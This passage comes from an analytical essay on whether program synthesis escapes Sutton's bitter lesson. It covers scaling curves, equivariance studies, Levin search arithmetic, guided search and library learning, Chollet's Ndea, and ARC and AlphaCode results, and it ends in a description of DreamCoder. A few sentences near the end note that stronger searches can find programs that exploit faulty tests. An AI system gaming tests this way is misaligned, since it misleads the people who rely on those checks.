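No human expert checked the scores. The models agreed moderately well on four questions, with coefficients between 0.57 and 0.69 on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement, but hardly at all on the fifth, and two of the three models came from the same company. A worse problem is that the instructions listed deep learning as an example of a general method and symbolic representations as an example of the opposite, so the rising scores may reflect little more than abstracts mentioning deep learning more often. The instructions also counted gradient descent as search, so the steady search score has almost no bearing on program search. Yousefi and Collins's workshop paper is reasonable evidence that the field changed direction, but not that the new direction gave better results, because citations measure popularity.

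### The crossing-curves model

A better test compares a method that has more built-in structure with one that has less, as compute or data grows. If the bitter lesson is right, the structured method should start ahead but level off, while the more general one keeps improving until it overtakes it. According to Sutton, most research projects end before that happens, so the researchers see only the period when the structured method is ahead.

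Researchers usually describe such curves with a power law:

`L(C) = E + F / C^γ`

Here L is the error and C is the training compute. E is the error that no amount of compute would remove, F sets where the curve starts, and γ sets how quickly the error falls. If E is zero, the curve is a straight line on a graph with logarithmic axes, and γ is its steepness.

Built-in structure can change any of the three constants. If it only lowers F, the structured method keeps the same proportional advantage and the curves never cross. If it lowers γ as well, the general method catches up. If it raises γ, the advantage of structure grows with compute, the reverse of what the bitter lesson predicts. If the structure is false in some cases that matter, it raises E, which sets a floor for the structured method. A general method that can get below that floor will overtake it, even from far behind.

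When E is zero for both methods, the curves cross where

`C = (F_general / F_structured)^(1 / (γ_general − γ_structured))`

If the two values of γ are close, a tiny error in measuring them can move the crossing by many powers of ten. Even accurate measurements of both curves over the tested range can therefore give almost no information about where, or whether, they cross outside it.

### Language models

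In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025) studied which improvements in language models become more valuable with scale. To test an earlier estimate that better algorithms had made training about 22,000 times more efficient between 2012 and 2023, they took a small transformer, the network design behind current language models, undid individual improvements, and measured how much more compute it needed to reach the same accuracy. Most of the improvements cut the compute needed by less than a factor of two. All the tested changes together, including the move from an older design called the LSTM, cut it by a factor of 7.9, compared with the 21.7 predicted by multiplying the separate savings.

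Gundlach and colleagues trained LSTMs and transformers of many sizes. An LSTM processes text one piece at a time and compresses everything so far into a fixed-size memory, whereas a transformer can access each earlier piece directly. The LSTM needed 7.9 times as much compute as the transformer to reach a modest level of accuracy, and 29 times as much to reach a higher level. Extrapolating to the training budgets of 2023, the researchers estimate that replacing the LSTM with an early transformer cut the compute needed by a factor of 352. A later correction to how developers divided compute between model size and data cut it by another factor of 3.7. Together, these two changes account for 88% of the efficiency gains they could reconstruct, measured on a logarithmic scale.

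The transformer was already ahead at the smallest scale, so these curves spread apart without crossing. The comparison is also only a partial test of Sutton's claim, because the LSTM's fixed memory isn't knowledge of language in the way a grammar rule is. But the result does show that a method's design can change γ, which several earlier studies had not found. The main weakness is extrapolation, since the largest transformer had 29 million parameters, or trained weights, and the factor of 352 applies to budgets far beyond those in the experiments. The two changes still accounted for most of the gains when the researchers varied the difference in slopes by 25% either way. But they concede that few people have studied how to scale LSTMs, so better settings might narrow the gap.

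If this is right, small experiments are a poor guide to which methods will do best, since an improvement that helps only at large scale may look useless in them. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) offers another explanation of the finding, that researchers developed algorithms suited to large scales because their budgets were growing. On that account, the record reflects both what works and what researchers chose to work on. Methods that received less of that effort, such as program search, may have more room to improve than their record suggests.

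### Images

The clearest case of a model with less built-in structure overtaking one with more is that of vision transformers and convolutional networks, although it happened as the amount of data grew. Convolution treats a pattern the same way wherever it appears and assumes that nearby pixels are related, while a vision transformer has to learn much of this. According to *Neural World Models for Computer Vision* (2023), vision transformers scored a few percentage points below convolutional networks of the same size when trained only on ImageNet's 1.3 million images, and matched or beat the best results only after training on much larger collections. *An Image is Worth 16x16 Words* (Dosovitskiy, Beyer and colleagues, 2020) also reports that vision transformers took substantially less compute to train than the leading convolutional networks.

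The crossing point can be moved. *Smaller, Faster, Cheaper* (2025) describes how Hugo Touvron and others responded with DeiT, a vision transformer designed to need less data by learning partly from imitating a trained convolutional network. DeiT had no convolutions, but it gained some of their benefit from the network it imitated. Human-designed structure can therefore speed up learning without remaining in the final system, which helps performance but doesn't help anyone who wants to inspect that structure.

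Vision transformers are still built on the assumption that pixels in the same small patch belong together. *An Image is Worth More Than 16x16 Patches* (2024) reports that transformers which treat every pixel separately gave better results, in three settings, than comparable networks that kept the assumption. Treating every pixel separately takes much more computation, because an image 224 pixels square contains 50,176 pixels but only 196 standard patches.

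### Symmetry in physics and chemistry

The results are quite different when the built-in structure is a law of physics. If someone rotates a group of colliding objects, the correct prediction of where they go next rotates in the same way. A network that guarantees this relationship is called equivariant.

*Does equivariance matter at scale?* (Brehmer, Behrends and colleagues, 2024) compared a standard transformer with an equivariant one. Each network took simulated rigid objects at two moments as input and predicted their positions at the next. The researchers varied the training compute from 10¹⁶ to 10¹⁹ arithmetic operations, with practically unlimited data. At every budget, the equivariant network's error was about half that of the standard one. The fitted curves for error, where C is the number of operations, were `1.03 / C^0.268` for the standard network and `0.14 / C^0.236` for the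 equivariant one.

The standard network's curve is slightly steeper. If both curves were exact, they would cross at around 10²⁷ operations. That is a hundred million times the largest budget in the experiment and about a hundred times what the largest language models used in 2024. But the uncertainty ranges for the two slopes overlap, and curves that never cross fit the measurements equally well. Brehmer and colleagues make no claim about budgets beyond the ones they tested.

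They also held compute fixed and reduced the number of different training examples, which widened the equivariant network's advantage. However, the standard network closed that gap when it trained on randomly rotated and shifted copies of the same examples for thousands of passes through the data. People still supplied the knowledge that physics is symmetric, but they put it into the training data instead of the architecture.

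The equivariant network's win is less decisive than it looks, for two reasons. At the standard network's fitted rate, halving the error takes about 13 times the compute. But the researchers measured compute by counting arithmetic operations, and networks with equal counts differed by as much as ten times in training time, partly because the equivariant one uses many small operations that graphics chips run inefficiently. In practice, this difference could cancel most of the advantage. The standard, supposedly general network also had plenty of built-in structure. Both networks were given information about which surfaces belonged to the same object and moved each object as a rigid body, and enforcing that rigidity improved the results substantially.

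Ngo and Ravanbakhsh (2025), in *Scaling Laws and Symmetry, Evidence from Neural Force Fields*, found a stronger effect in chemistry. Their networks learned from 34 million examples to predict the energy of molecules and the forces on their atoms. The researchers compared four designs, from one with no geometric constraints to one that represents directions in great detail and handles rotations exactly. The designs with more symmetry had steeper scaling curves, so their advantage grew with compute, whether measured in operations or in hours of chip time. Training an unconstrained network with a penalty for breaking the symmetry did not give the same benefit.

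This result is the opposite of what the bitter lesson predicts, but it may depend on which network was used for comparison. Ngo and Ravanbakhsh used an unconstrained network that passes messages between neighboring atoms, because ordinary transformers became unstable when scaled up. They also limited model size to what would fit on a single graphics chip. *A recipe for scalable attention-based MLIPs* (2026) describes networks that use the transformer's attention mechanism for the same kind of task. Its experiments removed built-in geometric components at several model and data sizes, and the results support the view that networks can learn such structure at scale. *Six Open Questions in Machine-Learned Interatomic Potential Foundation Models* (2026) describes an ongoing debate over whether to build symmetry in or let networks learn it.

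AlphaFold, DeepMind's system for predicting the shapes of proteins, is the best-known case of developers removing built-in structure. AlphaFold 2 attached a small coordinate frame to each amino acid and processed geometry in a way that did not depend on the protein's orientation. AlphaFold 3, released in 2024, predicts the positions of atoms directly, using a network that has no built-in rotational symmetry and trains on randomly rotated examples. According to Brehmer and colleagues, its developers found that building in this symmetry gave no benefit. But the developers changed much else at the same time, so this is not a controlled comparison. AlphaFold 3 also had to handle DNA, RNA and small molecules, which are not chains of amino acids, so some of the built-in structure that suited proteins in AlphaFold 2 did not carry over.

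### Why some curves cross

Built-in structure most plausibly keeps helping at scale when it is exactly true. Convolution's assumptions are good approximations, but they have exceptions, since distant parts of a picture are often related and the sky is usually at the top. A network that can learn these exceptions has an advantage once it has enough data. Rotational symmetry has no exceptions in an isolated physical system, so building it in excludes only wrong answers and doesn't raise the lowest error the network can reach.

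However, a designer can easily be wrong about whether a symmetry is exact. The falling objects in Brehmer and colleagues' study obey rotational symmetry only if the direction of gravity is an input that rotates with everything else. A designer who left out that input would build in a false assumption while believing it was a law of physics.

AlphaFold 3 and the attention-based chemistry networks show that building in structure isn't always worthwhile, even when the structure is exact. It can make a network slower on real hardware or harder to train, and training on rotated copies of the data is an easy way to teach the same structure. Exact structure avoids the error floor that a false assumption creates, but a general method can still match its performance, and developers may then prefer whichever is easier to scale.

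### What this means for program-based systems

None of these controlled experiments tested program search. They all compared neural networks trained by gradient descent, and the built-in structure being tested was a small part of the design. A program-based system has much more built-in structure, because all its knowledge has to fit into an explicit language. The physics programs for weather and oil are the closest comparison, but people wrote those by hand.

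The crossing-curves model suggests checking whether a program-based system has an error floor that more search can't lower. The small language for shortening names has one, because its operators `word`, `initial` and `join` assume that spaces separate the parts of a name. A name written in Chinese characters normally has no spaces, and searching longer through programs built from those three operators can't fix the resulting failure. A general-purpose programming language has no such floor, since it can express any computation, but a search that starts from it performs much worse at first.

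This narrows the objection's second premise. The measurements support it well where the operators of a language are approximations, as they would be for common sense, social behavior or the contents of photographs, but much less where the operators are exact, as in arithmetic, logic and parts of physics.

The chemistry networks also offer some evidence for the first premise, that the assurance comes from built-in structure. *Reference-free certification of machine-learning interatomic potentials* (2026) reports tests of whether such networks respect symmetry. Families with built-in rotational symmetry scored above 0.98, and mostly 1.000, while those that had to learn it scored near zero. Large-scale training sometimes produced mirror symmetry in networks that didn't enforce it, but the size of the training set alone did not predict when it would.

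A developer who needs a property to hold for every input therefore has a reason to build it in, even if a general network is just as accurate on average. But this guarantees only that property, so a network whose predictions rotate exactly with its input can still predict the wrong forces.

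## The mathematics of searching for programs

Sutton recommends search because it keeps improving as compute grows. Program synthesis scales in this sense only if extra compute keeps allowing the search to find more useful programs. How much the extra compute helps depends on how fast the number of candidate programs grows with their length, and a short calculation shows that unguided search scales very badly.

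### Blind enumeration

Suppose that a program is a chain of n steps and that each step can be any of b operators. There are b ways to choose the first step, b ways to choose the second, and so on, which makes `b^n` programs in all. A computer that can afford to test C candidates therefore reaches programs of length

`n = log C / log b`

Multiplying the compute by c adds `log c / log b` steps, however large the budget already was.

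A language with 30 operators has 30¹⁰ ten-step programs, about 5.9 × 10¹⁴. A computer that tests a billion programs per second could test them all in about a week. (Testing all the shorter programs first adds only about 3%.) There are about 1.4 × 10²² fifteen-step programs, which would take about 455,000 years. With a thousand times as much compute, the computer could search programs two steps longer in the same time. According to Knoop and Chollet, the cost of compute has fallen a hundredfold per decade since 1940. At that pace, blind search gains about 1.4 steps per decade, and it would be 37 years before a computer could test all the fifteen-step programs in a week.

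Logarithmic returns, meaning a fixed gain for each multiplication of compute, can still be large enough to be useful. Thompson and colleagues estimate that chess programs gained roughly 240 Elo points from each tenfold increase in compute, enough to turn an even match into one in which the stronger side scores about 80%. The same increase lets a blind program search reach programs only two thirds of a step longer, and useful programs often have hundreds of steps.

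Practical synthesizers do better than the formula suggests. Many programs compute the same thing, and if a million of the fifteen-step candidates were correct, the search would take about five and a half months. Splitting the problem helps far more. If the computer were given the correct data after the fifth and tenth steps, it could search for three five-step programs separately. Each search has about 24 million candidates, so all three would take less than a tenth of a second.

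Chaudhuri describes methods that use automatic deduction to split a specification into subgoals, and that discard a partial program as soon as they can prove that no completion will work. He adds that these methods have limited value unless logical requirements constrain the problem tightly. A few input-output pairs rarely show what the intermediate steps should look like. Some researchers therefore work on how to represent the problem. An episode of the podcast Abstract Synthesis covers one such attempt by Céline Hocquette, who breaks examples into facts about how their parts are related so that the search doesn't have to find long chains of reasoning.

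### Levin's universal search

In 1973 the mathematician Leonid Levin described a search over all possible programs that is, in a precise sense, as fast as any method can be. *Algorithmic Information Theory* (Hutter, 2007) introduces the idea with two algorithms. If nobody knows which will solve a problem faster, a computer can run both side by side and stop when either succeeds. This takes at most twice as long as running the faster one alone.

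Levin extended this to every program at once. There are infinitely many, so they can't all have equal shares of the computer's time. A program L bits long gets a share of `2^-L`, which halves with each extra bit. *A Variation of Levin Search for All Well-Defined Problems* (2017) gives a version that an ordinary computer can run:

1. Set a time budget t.
2. Run each program of up to log₂ t bits for at most `t × 2^-L` steps.
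3. Check every output, and stop if one solves the problem.
4. Otherwise double t and start again.

If the right program is L bits long and needs f steps to run, it gets enough of the budget to finish once t reaches about `2^L × f`. The whole search therefore takes about `2^L` times as long as running the program, or twice that with the earlier rounds included. Adding one bit of length increases the search time as much as doubling the program's running time.

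In the worked example, each choice among 30 operators takes about 4.9 bits, so a fifteen-step program takes about 74 bits. This again corresponds to about 1.4 × 10²² possible programs, so Levin's search is no faster here than blind enumeration. Its advantage is that it works even when some programs run for a very long time or never stop, and nobody has to specify in advance how long the right one will take.

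The method is optimal because the factor `2^L` does not depend on the size of the problem. Suppose the 74-bit program processes a list in a time proportional to the list's length. For long enough lists, Levin's search will then be faster than any algorithm whose time grows with the square of the length. But because of the factor of 1.4 × 10²², the list would need more than 10²² items, far more than any computer can hold. The factor is much larger for longer programs. For a program of 200 bytes, or 1,600 bits, which is about as long as two lines of text, it is about 10⁴⁸¹.

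"Optimal up to a constant" thus describes how running time grows as inputs become arbitrarily large, and a method can meet that standard without ever finishing on any input that exists. *The Fastest and Shortest Algorithm for All Well-Defined Problems* makes the same point about a more specialized search, which is preferable to Levin's in practice "because also constants matter". Later theorists reduced the multiplying factor to barely more than one by having the computer also search for proofs that a program is correct and fast. But as *The New AI* explains, the search for proofs adds a fixed delay, which may also be huge.

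*An effective Procedure for Speeding up Algorithms* reports that Levin's search has solved "rather difficult" machine-learning problems despite the large factor. Hutter credits the first practical versions to Jürgen Schmidhuber, who chose the programming language carefully, adjusted each program's share of time during the search, arranged training problems in order of difficulty and reused subroutines from problems already solved. These changes amount to early forms of the guide and the learned library, and they relied on a good deal of human judgment.

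### What a guide changes

Levin's search favors short programs because there is no better basis for choosing among them. *The New AI* gives a more general rule that if the search initially assigns the right program a probability P, and that program takes f steps to run, then the search takes about `f / P` steps. Length is only one way to set P, and a guide can instead set it from experience with earlier problems.

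Suppose a neural network trained on many solved tasks gives the correct next operator a probability of one third on average, compared with one thirtieth for a blind guess. If the computer draws programs at random according to these probabilities, it needs an expected 3¹⁵ tries, or about 14 million, to find the fifteen-step program. Running the network is slow, so suppose the computer manages only 10,000 tries per second instead of a billion. It still finds the program in about 24 minutes, compared with 455,000 years for blind guessing. The two methods take equally long at five steps, and blind guessing is faster for shorter programs.

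The average in this calculation is a geometric mean, because the probabilities multiply, so a single bad guess can make the search much longer. If the guide gives one of the fifteen correct steps a probability of only one in a thousand, the search takes five and a half days instead of 24 minutes. If it rules out a necessary operator, the search will never find the program, however much compute is available. This is most likely on a new kind of problem, where the earlier tasks are of little help.

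The expected number of tries falls steeply as the guide improves:

| Probability given to each correct step | Tries for 15 steps | Tries for 30 steps |
|---|---|---|
| 1/30 (no guide) | 1.4 × 10²² | 2.1 × 10⁴⁴ |
| 1/3 | 14 million | 2.1 × 10¹⁴ |
| 1/2 | 33,000 | 1.1 billion |
| 9/10 | 5 | 24 |

Guided search is still exponential in the length of the program. If the guide gives the correct choice at each step a probability of one third, a thousand times more compute extends the search by about six steps, compared with two without a guide. Improving the guide shrinks the number that is raised to a power. Going from one third to one half makes a fifteen-step search about 440 times faster and a thirty-step search about 190,000 times faster, whereas a computer that is ten times as fast speeds up both by a factor of ten. The longer the program, the more useful it is to put extra compute into training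 the guide rather than testing more candidates, so program search scales mostly through the learned guide.

Developers have moved toward using larger networks to guide the search for programs. Chaudhuri's early example of a guided system is RobustFill, which used a fairly small network to propose text-editing programs from examples. Later systems such as AlphaCode used much larger transformers trained on public code. Only experiments, not the arithmetic, can show whether more training will keep raising a guide's probabilities.

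### What a library changes

Library learning makes the program shorter. Suppose a system has added 70 operators to the original 30, and five calls to the new operators can replace the fifteen-step program. With 100 operators there are 100⁵, or 10¹⁰, programs of five calls, and blind search can try them all in ten seconds.

The new operators make programs that don't use them harder to find. If such a program has ten steps, each step is now a choice among 100 operators, so there are 10²⁰ candidates, and a search that used to take a week takes about 3,200 years. In this example, the larger language helps only if it shortens a program by more than about a quarter, for instance from fifteen steps to eleven.

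No language can avoid this trade-off. The shares of time in Levin's search can add up to at most one, a fact known as Kraft's inequality, so a language that shortens some programs has to lengthen others. Hutter also notes that most strings have no description shorter than themselves, because there are too few short descriptions. Fewer than one string in a thousand can be shortened by more than ten bits. No library would therefore help with most conceivable tasks. Library learning works only if the tasks people care about have parts in common, as physics problems have the dot product. That is a reasonable assumption for physics and mathematics, but a less certain one for running a hospital.

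A system can limit the slowdown by running searches in the old and new languages side by side, as in Hutter's example of two algorithms. The ten-step program then takes two weeks to find. A guide is faster if it learns when the new operators are irrelevant. If it still gives each correct step a probability of one third among 100 operators, it finds the ten-step program in about six seconds. So a library can grow without making the search unmanageable, but only if the guide improves with it.

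### Chollet and Knoop's proposal

François Chollet and Mike Knoop are prominent advocates of program synthesis as a route to general AI, but they reject brute-force search. Chollet created ARC-AGI, a set of puzzles in which the solver works out from a few examples how one colored grid becomes another. In 2024 Knoop estimated that having a language model write candidate programs and testing them all would require more than 100 million programs per puzzle. He said a large enough data center could do it, but he considered efficiency essential to intelligence. People solve such a puzzle by thinking of a couple of possibilities and checking those.

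Chollet favors programs because they generalize well. His textbook *Deep Learning with Python* compares two ways to sort numbers. A network trained to sort lists of five numbers needs a huge amount of data, still makes occasional mistakes, and must be retrained for lists of ten. A few lines of ordinary code can sort a list of any length. Networks are better at recognizing handwritten digits, a task where he guesses that thousands of lines of code might reach 90% accuracy. He therefore proposes combining networks for perception and intuition with programs for exact reasoning.

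He suggests two ways a network could speed up program search, and compares both to drawing a map. Finding a route through the Paris metro is a problem about discrete stations and connections, but a map with distances lets a traveler guess the right direction without trying every route. The first way is to map the possible grids so that a line from the input grid to the output grid passes near the intermediate stages. In the worked example, knowing two intermediate stages reduced a search of 455,000 years to a fraction of a second. The second is to map the programs themselves and direct the search to a promising region.

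Both suggestions depend on the space of useful programs being fairly smooth, so that similar problems tend to have similar solutions. Chollet thinks it "may look a lot like" a continuous surface. The evidence is mixed at best. Changing one operator can ruin a program, but programmers do seem to develop a feel for what kind of program a problem needs.

The proposal also includes a growing library of reusable program parts. The Decoder's *François Chollet on the end of scaling* describes a system that first extracts these parts from large datasets. For a new problem, the network suggests parts from the library, the symbolic search assembles them into a program, and anything useful in the result goes back into the library. In his textbook, Chollet imagines one library shared by all copies of the AI, so that they need to solve any given problem only once. By the arithmetic above, such a library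 would make blind search steadily harder, so the network has to be more selective about which parts it suggests as the library grows.

A neural network might well be good enough to guide the search even on problems where its own first answer would be wrong, because a guide needs to be only roughly right. This matters because Chollet's main criticism of neural networks is that they fail on unfamiliar problems. The network in the worked example gives each correct step a probability of one third, so if it wrote a single program and stopped, it would be right about once in 14 million attempts. With repeated tries and a reliable check, the system succeeds in 24 minutes.

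### Symbolic Descent

In January 2025 Chollet and Knoop announced a company, Ndea, to pursue this approach. Ndea compared the state of program synthesis to deep learning around 2012, and said it considered the two equally important. Its aim sounded more radical in April 2026, when it posted a quotation about building "an alternative to Deep Learning itself" using something called Symbolic Descent.

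According to Summify's *François Chollet*, a machine-made summary of a podcast interview with him, the new system would replace a network's numerical weights with the shortest symbolic model that explains the data. Symbolic Descent would find that model, as gradient descent finds the weights. The preference for short models comes from the minimum description length principle, which favors the explanation that is shortest when its exceptions are written out too. Chollet reportedly puts the chance of success at 10 to 15%.

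These descriptions give the goal but not the algorithm or any test results. Gradient descent avoids exponential search because a network's error changes smoothly with its weights, so the slope shows which way to adjust each one. If a program search could check after each step whether that step was correct, it would find the worked example's fifteen-step program in at most 15 × 30 = 450 tries. Usually it can't, because a program with fourteen correct steps may produce output that looks no better than that of a program with none. A general solution to this problem would be a major discovery. It would remove much of the need for a guide, and it would be a much stronger answer to the bitter lesson than the observation that synthesis is a kind of search.

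It is also unclear how completely Ndea would break with deep learning. The company said earlier that deep learning would guide the search, and Summify's notes on the interview still describe search guided by deep learning as similar to what the company is doing. Y Combinator's *Ndea* lists a team of 15, far smaller than the groups working on language models, so a lack of published results is weak evidence against the idea.

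### A third way, or deep learning that outputs programs?

If a program search succeeds mainly because of the neural network that guides it, program synthesis may escape the bitter lesson only by becoming deep learning. In *The biggest advance in AI since the LLM*, Gary Marcus, a longtime critic of relying on deep learning alone, draws the opposite conclusion from the success of hybrid systems. He points to leaked source code from Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, which includes a 3,167-line file of explicit rules with 486 branch points. He sees these rules as classical symbolic AI and concludes that the agent is better because it is a hybrid, not because of scaling.

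The leaked rules show that Anthropic's engineers found explicit code useful for controlling a language model, but not where the ability to write programs comes from. One way to find out is to remove each part of a system in turn and see how much worse it gets. In the worked example, the search takes 455,000 years without the guide, and the guide almost never succeeds without repeated tries and checking. Because both parts are indispensable, a system like this deserves to be called a third way.

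But a better guide reduces the amount of search needed. If it gives each correct step a probability of 0.95, a single attempt at the fifteen-step program succeeds 46% of the time, and at 0.99 it succeeds 86% of the time. The system is then a neural network that writes programs, with a check at the end and hardly any search. Improving the guide moves every such system in this direction, at least for problems of a given length, although harder problems will still need some search.

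Checking a program against its specification is still useful when a neural network helps find the program. Microsoft Research's *Neural-Guided Deductive Search* points out that a purely neural system doesn't guarantee that its program is correct. The paper's system therefore keeps a symbolic search, which reasons backwards from the specification, and adds a neural network to guide it.

People can also write the guide by hand. Case and Danger, in *Understanding is Compression, Problem-Solving is Search, Intuition is Pattern-Matching* (2026), built AlexNot, a system with no neural network. It uses hand-written pattern-matchers to guide an evolutionary search for short programs that fit the examples. AlexNot solved 13.33% of the public puzzles in ARC-AGI-2, the second version of Chollet's benchmark, with about 30 seconds of ordinary processor time per puzzle. An ensemble of AlexNot and a neural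 system scored 31.53% on the contest leaderboard. The developers could inspect the public puzzles while building the system, and 13% is a low score by 2026 standards, but AlexNot used very little computation. Its weakness as an answer to the bitter lesson is that people have to write more pattern-matchers for each new kind of puzzle.

What happens to the program after the search matters more for safety than how much of the search was neural. If the network only helps find a program that then runs alone, the safety case still holds. But Chollet defines intelligence as the ability to deal with new situations, so his system would keep writing new programs while in use, and the network guiding the search would be a permanent part of it. An explicit safety case would then have to include an automatic check on every new program before it ran, or else cover the network that proposes them.

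### Where people still have to choose

Even a guided search with a learned library needs a starting language, problems to train on and an evaluator. The bitter lesson is an objection to program synthesis only to the extent that people must put more effort into supplying these as tasks get harder. Work that people do only once, however laborious, does not stop a system from improving as compute grows.

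The choice of starting language can greatly affect how long it takes to find a program. Switching from one general-purpose language to another changes the length of the shortest program by at most a constant number of bits, however complicated the task. Hutter describes the proof of this as the birth of the field. But the time Levin's search takes grows exponentially with program length, so if one language needs 50 more bits than another for the same program, the search takes about 10¹⁵ times as long. People can avoid this slowdown by designing a special language for each domain, but the work then grows with the number of domains. They can also start from a general language and let library learning build the specialized operators, which takes no extra human effort if the system can solve enough easy problems to get started.

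The system needs easy problems to learn from, so its training set matters. In a day, the blind search in the worked example can reach programs of nine steps. A search guided by what was learned from those programs could reach about eighteen steps in a day, if the guide gives each correct step a probability of one third. But the system would get stuck if the training set had nothing between five steps and fifty. Someone has to arrange the problems in a sensible order, as Schmidhuber did, or generate them. A computer can produce unlimited training problems by writing random programs and recording what they do. Microsoft Research warns that guides trained on such data often miss real-world patterns and write unnatural programs that generalize poorly.

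Developers of large language models avoided this problem by training on code that people had already written. This code was abundant and cheap, but it is scarcest for problems that nobody has solved yet. Obtaining training problems could therefore become more expensive as systems take on unsolved problems, except in fields such as mathematics, where a system may be able to generate useful exercises for itself.

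The evaluator can also be built once and reused. A single proof checker works for every theorem that anyone can state formally. When the specification consists of examples, longer programs require only a few more. Suppose a wrong program has a one-in-a-thousand chance of passing any given example. Five examples are then enough to eliminate nearly all wrong ten-step programs, and eight are enough for fifteen-step programs.

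This calculation assumes that each new example is an independent test, which often isn't true. In the name-shortening task, a million two-word names would not reveal the mistake with "John von Neumann", so someone has to think of testing a longer name. A weak evaluator also becomes a bigger problem as search gets stronger. If one wrong program in a million passes the tests by luck, a search that tries 14 million candidates will find about 14 such programs before it finds the right one. Audible's *February 2026 Podcast Recap* (2026) lists "correct" programs that still behave badly as one of three recurring themes in Ndea's conversations with researchers.

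The work of writing an evaluator grows with the difficulty of the task for an agent that acts in the open world, where Russell expects stated objectives to be incomplete. An evaluator for a program that negotiates contracts would have to capture a large part of what its owner wants, including things the owner has never put into words. Developers can avoid much of this work by training a neural network to judge the results, but then the assurance that a program is good depends on a network that nobody can read.

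## Experiments on whether program search improves with compute

The arithmetic of program search suggests that extra compute helps more when it improves the guide than when it only tests more candidates. This can be tested by experiment. Researchers have varied the amount of search, the guide and the language, mostly on programming problems and the grid puzzles of Chollet's ARC-AGI benchmark.

An ARC task shows the solver a few pairs of colored grids, typically three. In each pair, a hidden rule turns the first grid into the second. The rule might be to fill every closed outline with yellow, or to slide each shape down until it hits something. The solver then has two attempts to apply the rule to a new grid. Grids are at most 30 by 30 cells, and each cell has one of ten colors. Chollet, Knoop and colleagues (2024), in *ARC Prize 2024*, explain that every task follows a different rule and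 requires only knowledge that small children have, such as what an object is and how to count. Two people who tried one of the hidden sets of 100 tasks scored 97% and 98%.

In a program search, the example pairs are the specification. A program can reproduce them all and still give the wrong output for the new grid, just as the name-shortening program did for "John von Neumann". All the ARC scores below are for the first version of the benchmark.

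### Testing more programs

In 2024 Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research had OpenAI's language model GPT-4o write Python programs to solve ARC tasks. He ran each program on the task's examples and had the model debug the most promising failures. According to *OpenAI o1 Results on ARC-AGI-Pub* (2024), a report by the contest's organizers, ARC Prize, he generated 2,048 programs per task and scored 43%. GPT-4o solved 5% of the same tasks when it answered directly. Greenblatt also varied the number of programs and found that accuracy rose linearly with the logarithm of that number.

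Knoop's figure of 100 million programs per puzzle is an estimate of what this method would need to reach 85%, the score required for the grand prize. The two scores imply how much each doubling of the search would have to add:

`100,000,000 / 2,048 ≈ 48,800 ≈ 2^15.6`

`(85 − 43) / 15.6 ≈ 2.7 percentage points per doubling`

The estimate depends heavily on this rate. At 3 points per doubling, 34 million programs would be enough, but at 2 points it would take more than 4 billion. Chollet and colleagues estimate that generating 100 million programs per task would cost millions of dollars for 100 tasks. Knoop and Chollet say compute has become a hundred times cheaper every decade. If that continues, in about 23 years the search would cost what Greenblatt's did.

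ARC Prize compares the curve to those of brute-force search and concludes that progress needs new ideas. But a logarithmic curve has a simple explanation that applies even if the search isn't crude. Suppose that GPT-4o writes a correct program for some tasks once in ten tries, for others once in a thousand, and for others once in a million. If the tasks are spread evenly over these levels of difficulty, each doubling of the number of tries solves the same number of new tasks. A much better model for guiding the search could produce a curve of the same shape that started higher. Greenblatt's experiment put all the extra compute into the search, so the curve shows the effect of more search when the model stays the same.

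*Competition-Level Code Generation with AlphaCode* (2022) reports tests of AlphaCode, a DeepMind system that writes programs for programming contests. The system generated up to a million programs per problem and chose ten to submit. The share of problems solved again rose roughly with the logarithm of the number of programs generated. It rose faster when a larger model guided the search, so larger models could match a smaller model's score with exponentially fewer programs.

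Prior training on human-written code made an even larger difference. A network with a billion parameters that trained only on contest problems solved 10.5% of them when it generated 100,000 programs for each. The same network solved 12.4% with only 1,000 programs each if it had first trained on code from GitHub, a website where programmers share their work. The GitHub training therefore helped more than a hundredfold increase in search did. It also took compute, but developers do this training only once and can use the result on every later problem.

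### Finding a correct program and recognizing it

AlphaCode was also limited by its evaluator. Each contest problem came with a few example tests, which eliminated more than 99% of the programs. With a million programs per problem, the largest model produced at least one that passed the examples for 92% of the problems. But the best score with ten submissions was only 34%, because many programs that passed the examples failed the hidden tests. The developers improved selection by running the surviving programs on extra inputs and grouping those that behaved alike. For the billion-parameter network, this raised the score from 24.2% to 28.4%, still far below what perfect selection would have achieved.

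*Large Language Monkeys* (Brown, Juravsky and colleagues, 2024) measured the two difficulties separately. It found that coverage, the share of problems for which at least one attempt is correct, kept rising as the number of attempts grew by a factor of 10,000. Whether the extra correct answers were useful depended on the evaluator.

A real software project's own tests can be used to check a proposed bug fix. In one collection of bugs from such projects, a DeepSeek model fixed 15.9% with one attempt per bug and 56% with 250 attempts per bug. The best single-attempt system at the time fixed 43%. Extra attempts could also cost less than using a better model. With five attempts per bug, the DeepSeek model fixed 29.6% of the bugs for $10.80, while Claude 3.5 Sonnet fixed 26.7% with one attempt per bug for $51.

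Mathematical word problems have no such tests. When a small Llama model made 10,000 attempts at each problem instead of 100, the share of problems with at least one correct attempt rose from 82.9% to 98.4%. Brown and colleagues tried to pick out the correct attempts by choosing the most common answer, by having a second neural network score the attempts, and by combining the two. With the best of these methods, the share of problems answered correctly rose only from 40.5% to 41.4%, because the methods missed most of the correct answers that the extra attempts had added.

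Coverage can also exaggerate what a model can do. On the word problems, the coverage of Pythia-160M, a tiny language model, rose from 0.27% with one attempt to 57% with 10,000. Since the researchers checked only the final answer, which is often a short number, many of these successes were probably lucky guesses. Guessing is much less likely to produce a correct contest program, and none of the eight Pythia models solved any contest problem in 10,000 attempts. The arithmetic predicts this failure when a guide gives the right program almost no probability.

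Even automated tests can be wrong. For 11.3% of the software bugs, the tests gave inconsistent results on the same repair. In the contest collection, 122 problems came with correct Python solutions, and the tests for 35 of these problems rejected at least one correct solution. A stronger search can't fix either fault, and it may find programs that exploit them.

### Growing the language

DreamCoder, the system that built its own vector operations, put compute into the guide and the language as well as the search. Ellis, Wong and colleagues (2020), in *DreamCoder*, describe a cycle of three phases:

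1. In the waking phase, DreamCoder searches for programs that solve its training tasks, starting with those that a neural network considers most likely.
2. In the abstraction phase, it rewrites the successful programs in equivalent forms, looks for fragments they share, and adds a fragment to the language if this makes the library and the programs shorter in total.
3. In the dreaming phase, it assembles random programs from the enlarged language and uses the tasks they define, along with tasks it has already solved, to train the network.

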